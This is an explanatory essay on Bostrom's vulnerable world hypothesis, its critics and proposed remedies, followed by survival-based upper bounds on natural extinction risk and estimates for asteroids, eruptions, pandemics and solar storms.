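Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version refers to a set of capabilities rather than a single invention, so the danger could come from several technologies that are harmless separately. Under this version, devastation will be extremely likely, though not certain, unless people have moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies as technology.

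Limited policing, limited global governance and diverse motives define that condition. Bostrom counts policing as limited unless states can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every state forbids murder, for example, but murders still happen. Global governance is limited because governments cannot reliably cooperate when vital national security interests are at stake. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and could have greatly reduced the danger by giving up most of their warheads, but achieved only limited disarmament. Motives are diverse enough that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

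Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition or the vulnerability might close. In the easy nukes story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the method, and closes if people find affordable protection or lose the ability to make the bombs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom gives no probability that the hypothesis is true. He thinks technological vulnerabilities are plausibly a greater risk than natural ones, but adds that this is less clear for civilizational devastation than for existential catastrophe.

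The long record of harmless invention is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Suppose people have made 500 million discoveries, each with the same chance of being a black ball. If that chance were above about 1 in 720 million, humanity would more likely than not have drawn one by now. But even at 1 in 720 million, the risk over the next 500 million discoveries would be 50 per cent, and those will probably take much less time than the first 500 million did. The chance per discovery may also be rising. No improvement to a stone axe could have devastated the world, so we can learn little from early discoveries about what a modern biology laboratory might find.

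### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes the types by who causes the devastation and why. In a **Type-1** vulnerability, a technology such as easy nukes is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The more damage each use does, the less easy the technology has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen in that year that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

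In a Type-1 case, attackers can destroy civilization without cooperating, even if none of them could do it alone. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and a few hundred successes would be enough.

A **Type-2a** vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have retaliated after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find, and this made attacking first much less attractive. Suppose instead that someone had invented an easy way to track submarines, that land-based missiles had been easier to destroy, and that nobody could detect a launch in time. The side that struck first might then have escaped retaliation, so each government would have had a reason to attack out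 of fear that the other would, even if neither wanted a war.

Researchers disagree about how close the real Cold War came to this. Bostrom cites Carl Lundgren's 2013 estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who held that the probability of war was always very low.

In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause this, but each would have ordinary reasons to keep burning fuel. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might persuade half the world's people to do something that would devastate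 civilization if that many did it.

In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who reasonably expect it to be beneficial devastate civilization by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment destroys the planet by starting a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form. Physicists who have analysed this possibility consider it negligible, but such analyses can contain mistakes. American scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

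The classification depends on what people would have done if they could have coordinated. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom counts this as Type 2a, because the race would have caused the disaster. In a Type-0 case, even a perfectly coordinated world would decide to proceed. Bostrom's remedies might not prevent such a disaster, because a world government with an excellent police force could also approve the fatal experiment.

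### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. Bostrom therefore considers four ways to avoid it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. A worldwide halt would also need much the same institutions as his other remedies. A government that could find and stop every inventor could presumably find and stop most bomb-makers, so it could let most inventors carry on.

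Differential technological development needs less control than a halt, but it assumes that people can tell something about a ball before they draw it. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, and joins some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling out one brings others with it. Even a short delay to a dangerous technology could matter if its risk accumulated every month until a defence was ready. Scientists sometimes say that if they do not develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if their work does not affect when a discovery is made, they are wasting their time and should stop anyway.

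Nielsen adds that protective technology is often a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He would like financial incentives to correct this, including taxes on technologies that harm third parties, but he thinks the general problem of reconciling markets and liberal institutions with differential development is unsolved.

Critics who favour rapid progress doubt that governments could sort technologies well enough. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium would bind companies that make reactor fuel, but a government secretly building a bomb would ignore it, so the ban might mainly slow the peaceful use. This is a real risk, but the ban would also reduce the published civilian research that a secret weapons programme benefits from. Bostrom himself cautions that when a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, differential development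 only delays the danger.

Changing people's motives would do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities, because some of them would need only one willing person anywhere in the world. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so he argues that the probability should be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which leaves too few attackers in about 10 per cent of cases if the range covers three orders, and in about 5 per cent if it covers six.

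Motives matter more in Type-2a cases, where a few governments make the decisions. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In Type-2b cases, people would have to become much more altruistic to resist even small rewards.

That leaves policing and governance. To show what extreme policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. He says the Orwellian name is deliberate. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

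Policing has to be this intensive because a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 groups a year tried to release a pathogen that could kill billions, and the police had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all of them would be about 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent it would be about 90 per cent, which still leaves a 1 in 10 chance every year that at least one group succeeds.

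Surveillance does not solve Type-2a vulnerabilities, because governments themselves are the danger and more powerful governments might fight worse wars. For these cases, Bostrom turns to a global authority that could forbid every state to use the technology and enforce the ban. It would not have to govern anything else, and it could even be a single dominant superpower.

Bostrom also argues that people may have to build these institutions before they know of any specific threat. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, and a surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a published biology result within days. One option is to build the surveillance system and leave it mostly unused until an emergency. He accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody could later switch the system on for other purposes.

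Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen policing and governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He declines to judge whether it outweighs the objections, so many readers are wrong to think he recommends the Panopticon. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines.

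### Antidotes, and the danger of the remedy

The critics who favour rapid progress also argue that slowing down could make a vulnerable world more dangerous, because some discoveries protect against others. A cheap vaccine, for example, could neutralize an engineered virus. If people already have the antidote when a threat appears, civilization is never vulnerable to it. If the dangerous discovery comes first, civilization is exposed until somebody finds the antidote, and slower research makes that period longer. The critics conclude that research should move quickly and that many people should pursue it at once.

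The second part of this advice helps less than it seems to. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one ball that is its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together only about 9 per cent of the time, and the black ball still comes out in an earlier handful about 45 per cent of the time. Drawing balls together makes a large difference only if each handful is a large part of the urn.

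Finding a defence quickly is more useful when the danger builds up gradually. If a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, finding the defence after five years instead of ten roughly halves the total risk. But speed does not help with a Type-0 accident, which happens as soon as people try the technology, and it helps very little if somebody uses a new weapon within days.

Bostrom's defenders reply that discovering an antidote does not by itself make people safe. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, in one place, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and persuade billions of people to take it. Faster research does not speed up all of these steps, nor does it make governments negotiate faster. The critics answer that relative cost is what matters, so a virus costing $5 per infection calls for a vaccine costing about $1 per dose. Such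 a vaccine would help, but the critics' argument assumes that every threat has a cheap enough antidote, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The critics also argue that the proposed solution, a world government with total surveillance, is itself a catastrophic risk. Some of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. A world government would have to suppress dissent to keep its power, and it would have every reason to develop advanced weapons while denying them to others. It would also want to prevent innovation that might create rival centres of wealth and influence. A state set up to make continued discovery safe might therefore create the kind of static society that Deutsch thinks will eventually be destroyed.

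Bostrom anticipates much of this criticism. He warns that a world government captured by the wrong group might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His defenders add that controls could be temporary and limited to particular technologies, without any single world state. The critics have good historical reason to doubt that a government would give up such powers once the emergency was over. Their objection is strong against permanent, universal surveillance but much weaker against measures such as background checks in high-risk laboratories, which Bostrom also proposes and some of the critics would accept.

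Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while reliably protecting liberty and privacy. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means strong practical safeguards rather than a mathematical proof. He sees obvious improvements to try, which encourages him, because past surveillance systems had little outside oversight. But he offers no design, and a system that prevented its operators from abusing it would still have to catch nearly every attacker.

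### Friendly worlds and a map of the urn

Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as an alternative to Bostrom's. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the semi-anarchic condition. This is roughly the converse of Bostrom's claim, not its exact negation, and Nielsen thinks there is a continuum of positions between the two. He says he assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, and that many technology enthusiasts still treat this as obvious without arguing for it.

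To show that a vulnerable world could look safe, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and would find the idea absurd. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

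Lightning is a problem for this example. It produces intense heat and can split carbon dioxide, so over millions of years it might well have ignited the sand before any chemist did. Natural events would probably have already set off most dangers that need only a spark. But dangers that need an unlikely arrangement of materials could remain undiscovered, as Nielsen himself says of exotic forms of water, because random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. A person who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. The example therefore shows why not knowing of a danger is poor evidence of safety, but it is no evidence that Earth has a danger like this.

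In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a blind draw. He proposes that researchers map the "tech tree", the network of dependencies between technologies, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to that of a driver who opens the bonnet of a broken-down car, sees thousands of parts and despairs. A good mechanic knows roughly how the parts fit together and which of them tend to fail. The equivalent knowledge of technology would come from combining forecasting methods with "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics allows but nobody can build yet.

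Critics might say that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. Ćirković answers that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Ćirković concedes that such examples do not prove the problem solvable, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too generous to the proposal. A mechanic learns from thousands of cars that have broken down, but nobody has seen a finished technology tree. A detailed map would also be useful to the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information, and Szilard's dilemma would apply to every black ball on the map. A rough map that identified risky fields without giving recipes would avoid some of this danger and might be enough to guide research funding.

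Ćirković also thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to where the apocalyptic residual comes from. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković names the "Ye Wenjie effect" after her and suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. If so, oppressive surveillance could create more of the attackers it is meant to catch. A character in a novel is weak evidence for this, and by Bostrom's own arithmetic, changing the size of the residual would probably make only a modest difference to Type-1 risk. But the mechanism is plausible enough to count against heavy-handed policing.

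### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Deutsch argues that open societies can counter dangerous inventions by creating defensive knowledge faster than their enemies create threats. Progress depends on criticism, and people who want to destroy civilization tend to belong to movements that forbid it. They also usually have fewer scientists and less money. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both trained scientists and money, failed in its attempts at biological attack. On this view, halting innovation would give up the defenders' main advantage, especially if some of their enemies ignored the halt.

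The argument works best when attackers have to invent something difficult themselves. In the easy nukes story, Szilard makes the discovery while trying to protect civilization, and the attackers only copy it. An open society that publishes its research can therefore arm its enemies even if they never have an original idea. Deutsch's enemies of civilization also don't cause the disaster in every type of vulnerability. In the safe first strike scenario, two inventive societies might threaten each other, and faster research on both sides could make their arms race worse.

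Faster defenders can still lose if no adequate defence is physically possible. Deutsch holds that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, but this applies to weapons as much as to defences. It does not guarantee that every possible weapon has a possible defence, let alone one that costs less than the attack. After eighty years of research, nobody has a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack. Countries depend on deterrence and on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, and neither would work against people who did not mind dying and could build a bomb from window glass.

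Deutsch could reply that defence includes more than shields. People can also disperse, build refuges or settle other planets. Ćirković considers space settlement the strongest protection against almost all such risks, although he admits it is not a near-term prospect. Deutsch could also point out that treaties, inspections and police forces are products of knowledge. But if he counts these as defences, his position moves much closer to Bostrom's, since Bostrom says a vulnerable world would need better institutions.

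A civilization can also lose because its defence arrives too late. One that never stops innovating has no restart time, so it is safe from a new threat if the time *D* needed to develop and deploy a defence is no longer than the warning *W*. *W* may be decades for an asteroid but only days for a weapon that anyone can copy from a published paper, and a vaccine takes months even for very capable researchers. General progress shortens *D*, but only a defence that is already in place reduces it to zero. Air filtration and disease monitoring could provide some of this protection before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. For other threats, defenders would have to learn from the first attack, which they can do if it kills thousands of people but perhaps not if it kills billions.

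## What the natural record says about the danger of standing still

A civilization that stopped inventing would draw no more black balls, but it would still face asteroids, eruptions and new diseases. Deutsch holds that it would eventually meet something it could not survive, but he gives no rate. The rate is hard to estimate because nobody has observed a human extinction, and adding up the known hazards would leave out undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by basing their estimate on how long humans have already survived.

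### How survival limits the risk

Suppose that the hazard rate for extinction from natural causes is a constant μ per year. This is a simplification, but fossils from many groups of animals suggest that it is a reasonable one. If *T* is the length of time the species lasts, the survival formula then reduces to

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

The method uses this formula in reverse, testing possible values of μ by how probable each would have made our survival so far. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so we can dismiss that rate. If it were 1 in a million, the chance would be about 82 per cent, so our survival gives no reason to doubt that rate.

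Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this probability the likelihood of the rate. They compare it with the likelihood of a rate so low, 1 in 100 million a year, that survival would have been almost certain. To find the rate at which the relative likelihood falls to some small value ε, we solve for μ:

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{t}$$

For a relative likelihood of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives an upper bound on extinction risk of 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000, a year. For a relative likelihood of one in ten, the logarithm is 2.3 and the bound is about 1 in 87,000 a year. The first bound is close to certain. The second is weaker, because a species that faced a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would still last 200,000 years one time in ten.

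A longer record gives a tighter bound. A Moroccan fossil suggests that our species is about 315,000 years old, which lowers the one-in-ten figure to 1 in 137,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, goes back about 2 million years, and using that record lowers the figure to 1 in 870,000.

The genus is a more debatable yardstick than the species, because it has survived for 2 million years while *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and several other species within it died out. In the paper's data, the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. That implies an extinction rate of very roughly 1 in a million a year, close to the tightest bound. Our own ancestors may also have caused some of those extinctions, and we face no comparable outside threat today.

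Small annual rates add up over long periods, as the table shows for the three main bounds.

| Highest annual rate | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.1% | about 1.1% |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 0.1% | about 1.1% | about 11% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 0.7% | about 7% | about 50% |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. A risk of extinction from natural causes above the middle row's 11 per cent within ten thousand years would fit badly with our survival so far, while a much lower risk would fit very well. For machines that have never failed, engineers sometimes estimate the chance of failure per trial as 1 divided by three times the number of trials. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) applies this rule to 200,000 years of human survival and gets about 2 in a million a year.

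Over a million years, even the tightest bound allows a chance of extinction as high as 68 per cent. The record therefore can't refute Deutsch's claim that a stagnant civilization will eventually be destroyed, but it shows that natural extinction is very unlikely soon.

### Whether survivorship bias spoils the calculation

Humanity's long survival may be a poor guide to the risk of natural extinction, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. If science takes a very long time to develop, any species that has scientists will have a long past, even if nearly every species like it died out early.

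To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to the model. After *Homo sapiens* appears, people must reach what the paper calls "observerhood", the ability to collect and analyse evidence of their own survival. The researchers then recalculate the likelihoods on the assumption that people reached this stage before they died out. They try four versions:

1. Observerhood depends on a single chance event that is equally likely every year, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible.
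2. It depends on a single event that becomes more likely with time, perhaps because populations grow.
3. It requires several chance events in sequence.
4. It takes a fixed amount of time, with no element of chance.

In the first version, the bias is never large. Even if the event would normally take billions of years, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

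The reason is that species that produce observers despite a high risk of extinction tend to do so early. Suppose that a species typically dies out within 1,000 years, while the step that produces observers typically takes a million. Nearly all such species disappear before they have any scientists. In the few exceptions, the step happened after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk, even though only survivors can read it. The second and third versions give the same result for moderate settings. With two steps instead of one, for example, the typical record would be about 2,000 years long.

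The fixed-time version removes this protection because nobody can be early. If observerhood takes exactly τ years, the likelihood becomes

$$e^{-\mu (t - \tau)}$$

and only the time since τ counts as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, for instance, we could learn only from the last 5,000, and the one-in-ten bound would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 a year. The second and third versions can also break the bound, but only with settings that make them almost identical to the fourth. One such setting involves 16 steps in sequence, and gives less than a one in a trillion chance of observers within the first 10,000 years.

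The bound fails only if early science was practically impossible, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that any biological or cultural process is so strictly timed. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Making beads and blades is very different from dating fossils, but a gap of more than 100,000 years between human groups is hard to reconcile with a fixed schedule.

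Evidence from other animals avoids most of the problem, since we could exist whether or not some ancient antelope species died out. The paper cites estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. This is well below the two bounds from *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the one from the genus *Homo*. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years even on a generous count, or about one every 30 million years.

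### What the limit covers and what it misses

This method doesn't require a list of hazards, because whatever natural threats exist, including those no scientist has imagined, have had at least 200,000 years to destroy us. The bound therefore covers the unforeseeable threats that Deutsch's argument depends on, provided that nature has not recently become more dangerous. Since people innovated very little for nearly all of those 200,000 years, the record is close to a trial of standing still, carried out at a far lower level of knowledge than ours.

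However, this calculation counts only extinctions. A disaster that killed half of all people every 20,000 years would have struck ten times since our species appeared without changing the result. Baum considers this the main weakness of the argument. People have lived in civilizations of any kind for only about 10,000 years, and the present global one is much younger. By the same formula, 10,000 years without a natural disaster that ended civilization everywhere gives a one-in-ten bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3 per cent a century. For an electrified world economy about 150 years old, the bound is 1 in 65 a year, which is too loose to be much use.

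Modern life has also exposed us to new harms from natural events. Hunter-gatherers had no electricity to lose, and a failed harvest on another continent did not affect them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, but argue that the record is still informative about a risk that has grown. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14 on the loosest bound, or 870 on the tightest, which would make most of that risk human-made.

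This divides the blame fairly, but it does not help a civilization decide whether to stop, because those modern conditions would remain after a halt. The only way to measure the risk of lesser disasters is to ask whether each hazard could reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation (15 per cent of people dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade).

### Asteroids

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the United States government (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), estimates that an object about 30 metres across hits every 100 years or so and can destroy an area the size of a city. An object 300 metres across, which could ruin a country, hits about every 100,000 years. An object 3 kilometres across, which would have effects across the world, hits about every 10 million years.

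These estimates are uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite intervals of 6 million years for asteroids of at least 5 kilometres and 500,000 years for objects of at least 1 kilometre. The 6-million-year figure and the RAND figure cannot both be right, because bigger asteroids must be rarer than smaller ones.

Most 30-metre objects fall on ocean or thinly populated land and kill few people or none. A large impact is deadly everywhere because it throws up enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests. In *Nature* in 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an impact by an object about 2 kilometres wide, which they expected to kill a large fraction of the world's population. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide, and scholars disagree about whether any people would survive a similar impact.

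Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. Taking that into account, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit Earth in the coming century. Comets are harder to find in advance, so they now make up a larger share of the remaining impact risk.

Smaller impacts could be dangerous indirectly, because they could be mistaken for nuclear explosions. Baum counts seven between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction, though none led to war. A stagnant civilization could reduce this risk without new technology by giving up its nuclear warheads.

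### Volcanic eruptions

Large explosive eruptions are much more frequent than large impacts. Each step on the volcanic magnitude scale means ten times as much erupted material. The last magnitude 7 eruption was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. According to Eos, it killed tens of thousands of people, and its haze in the upper atmosphere caused food shortages in Europe and North America the following year.

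Cassidy and Mani, two volcanologists, compare two ways of estimating how often magnitude 7 eruptions occur. Deposits of volcanic rock suggest one about every 1,200 years, but erosion removes some of the deposits. Sulphur preserved in ice cores suggests that eruptions with a similar effect on climate occur every 625 years. The chance of at least one eruption of magnitude 7 or above this century is about 1 in 6 based on the ice cores, or about 1 in 12 based on the rock deposits.

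Ice cores are probably a better guide to the danger than ash deposits, because sulphur cools the climate and ash mostly does not. Some magnitude 7 eruptions may have released about as much sulphur as eruptions a hundred times larger. To illustrate the effects of cooling, Cassidy and Mani use a study of a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which world temperatures fell by 1.8°C for five years and crop production fell by 11 per cent. Most estimates of the cooling after Tambora are well under 1°C, so the comparison suits only the most sulphurous eruptions. Even then, most people could survive an 11 per cent loss if governments shared food and farmers fed less grain to animals, but it could kill millions in poor countries if they did not.

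Trade adds to the uncertainty. The University of Birmingham quotes Cassidy as saying that the world now has eight times as many people as in 1815 and more than forty times as much trade. An eruption near the Strait of Malacca could close one of the busiest shipping routes, and one near Taiwan could stop much of the world's computer chip production. Climate change may also strengthen the cooling, by up to 60 per cent according to one study that the two volcanologists cite.

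A supereruption, of magnitude 8 or more, would be much worse. Willis and colleagues estimate that one occurs every 15,000 years or so on average, and Cassidy and Mani put the average at 17,000 years (range 5,200 to 48,000). Older estimates were much longer, and *A giant volcano could end human life on Earth*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, still uses a range of 45,000 to 714,000 years. If the newer figures are right, humans have already lived through about a dozen supereruptions.

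The most violent of these eruptions was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Sparks (2022), in *Supervolcanic eruption*, estimates that it cooled the globe by 3–5°C for several years. Later evidence has weakened the theory that it nearly wiped out our species. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that flourished before and after the eruption. But some of these climate records average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

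Hunters on an African coast could turn to shellfish, but today's eight billion people depend on farms. World grain stocks usually cover about four months of consumption, so several years of deep cooling would exhaust them. The Gulf News piece cites an unnamed modelling study in which a supereruption kills 10 per cent of the world's population. That would be over 800 million people, which is below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation, but nobody can estimate the deaths from such a famine precisely enough to rule out reaching it. A supereruption, which has about a 0.6 per cent chance of happening each century, should therefore count as a possible cause of devastation.

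Frequent, moderate eruptions may do more harm in total. *Volcanic winters have happened before*, an EA Forum post, estimates a 20 per cent chance per century of volcanic cooling by more than 1°C over land. It estimates an average of around 200,000 deaths a year, mostly from events with cooling of 1–4°C. Both figures come from one person's model, and its stated uncertainty is large.

The only volcanic events strongly linked to mass extinctions are flood basalts, in which lava pours out over huge areas for hundreds of thousands of years. One begins every 20 to 30 million years.

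### Pandemics

Disease has been the deadliest natural hazard in recorded history. Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic severe enough to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, about 8 million people today, has a 1.6 per cent chance of occurring each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a century is 80 per cent. COVID-19 passed the 0.1 per cent mark once researchers included deaths missing from the official counts. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, equivalent to 80 million to 410 million people today.

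The Black Death was worse still. Most estimates of its toll in Europe between 1347 and 1353 range from a third of the population to 60 per cent. The historian Ole Benedictow, at the upper end, estimates about 50 million deaths among 80 million people. The world then had perhaps 400 million inhabitants, so European deaths alone would be about 12 per cent of humanity on his figures, or 7 per cent if a third of Europeans died. Plague also killed a large share of the people of Egypt and Syria, so the total may have passed 15 per cent. That would make the Black Death the only natural disaster of the past thousand years to reach Bostrom's threshold.

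The higher estimates of the plague's death toll have become harder to defend. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace farming across Europe, and found that it declined steeply after the plague in some regions but not at all in others. If whole regions escaped, the continent probably lost a smaller share of its people than the worst local records suggest.

Diseases can kill an even larger share of a population with no previous exposure to them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. War, forced labour and hunger made those epidemics deadlier, and the deaths were spread over a century or more. But the case shows that there is no natural limit of 5 per cent, or even 50, on the share of a population that can die.

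Air travel could now spread plague much faster, but antibiotics cure it, and public health officials know how it is transmitted. A civilization that stopped innovating would still have those antibiotics, but it would have no new ones as bacteria kept evolving resistance. Deutsch's argument is most convincing here, because pathogens, unlike asteroids, can adapt to the defences people already have.

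A natural pandemic could devastate civilization, though extinction is much less likely. A pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including remote islanders, and kill or sterilize nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find no credible account of how a natural disease could do this without some other disaster contributing. Disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. However, our ancestors' survival is weaker evidence about disease than about asteroids. An ancient pathogen might have killed an isolated band and died out with its victims, leaving no trace for archaeologists, but the same pathogen could spread worldwide today.

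### Solar storms and shifts in climate

A solar storm can interfere with power lines, satellites and radio without hurting anyone directly. The best-known, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraph networks. Baum collects estimates of how often a storm of that size occurs, ranging from once in 100 years to once in 500, which gives a chance of between 18 and 63 per cent per century. Much larger events took place in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, before there was any electrical infrastructure to damage.

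We can learn almost nothing about the danger of solar storms from humanity's survival record. In 1989 a storm much weaker than the Carrington event of 1859 cut power to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. Studies estimate the damage from a repeat of the 1859 storm at as high as trillions of dollars, with recovery taking several years. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so even this would be far less than losing half of it for a decade. Nobody has carefully studied what a storm like that of 775 would do to a modern grid. If it destroyed large transformers on several continents at once, cities could lose water, refrigeration and medical care for months. Such a storm might cause devastation, but there is too little evidence to say how likely that is.

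Protection against solar storms depends more on spending than on discovery, because engineers already know how to shield equipment and stockpile spare transformers. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* assesses pandemics, Tambora-sized eruptions, geomagnetic storms and sea-level rise. It gives each a return period of at most a few hundred years and notes that regulators often demand precautions against events that frequent. A stagnant civilization could take many of these precautions, and continued innovation would not guarantee that they were taken.

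Natural climate change happens more slowly. Ice ages come and go over roughly 100,000 years. Humans have survived glacial conditions, but civilization arose entirely within the present warm interval, which began about 10,000 years ago. If the ice returned, it would cover some of the best farmland in the northern hemisphere. However, according to studies that Baum cites, the greenhouse gases that people have already released or are likely to release should postpone the next glaciation by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

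Abrupt climate shifts would leave less time to adjust. Greenland ice shows that temperatures there jumped by around 10°C within decades some 25 times during the last ice age. Nothing on that scale has happened in the past 8,000 years, so such jumps are probably a feature of glacial climates. If one happened now, it could disrupt rainfall and harvests severely enough to cause devastation, but nobody has a useful estimate of how likely that is.

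Exploding stars could damage the ozone layer badly enough to threaten extinction, and no foreseeable technology could prevent it. The shortest estimates put about 100 million years between explosions close enough to do this, so such explosions add almost nothing to the total risk.

### The danger short of extinction

The known rates of natural devastation are far higher than the upper bounds on natural extinction. If a plague as bad as the Black Death occurs once in 2,000 years, the chance per century is about 5 per cent, before allowing for modern medicine or travel. That estimate rests on only one or two events, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Supereruptions add perhaps 0.6 per cent, and large asteroids about 0.01 per cent, or less now that astronomers have tracked most of them. By comparison, the middle bound on extinction from all natural causes together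 is about 0.1 per cent per century.

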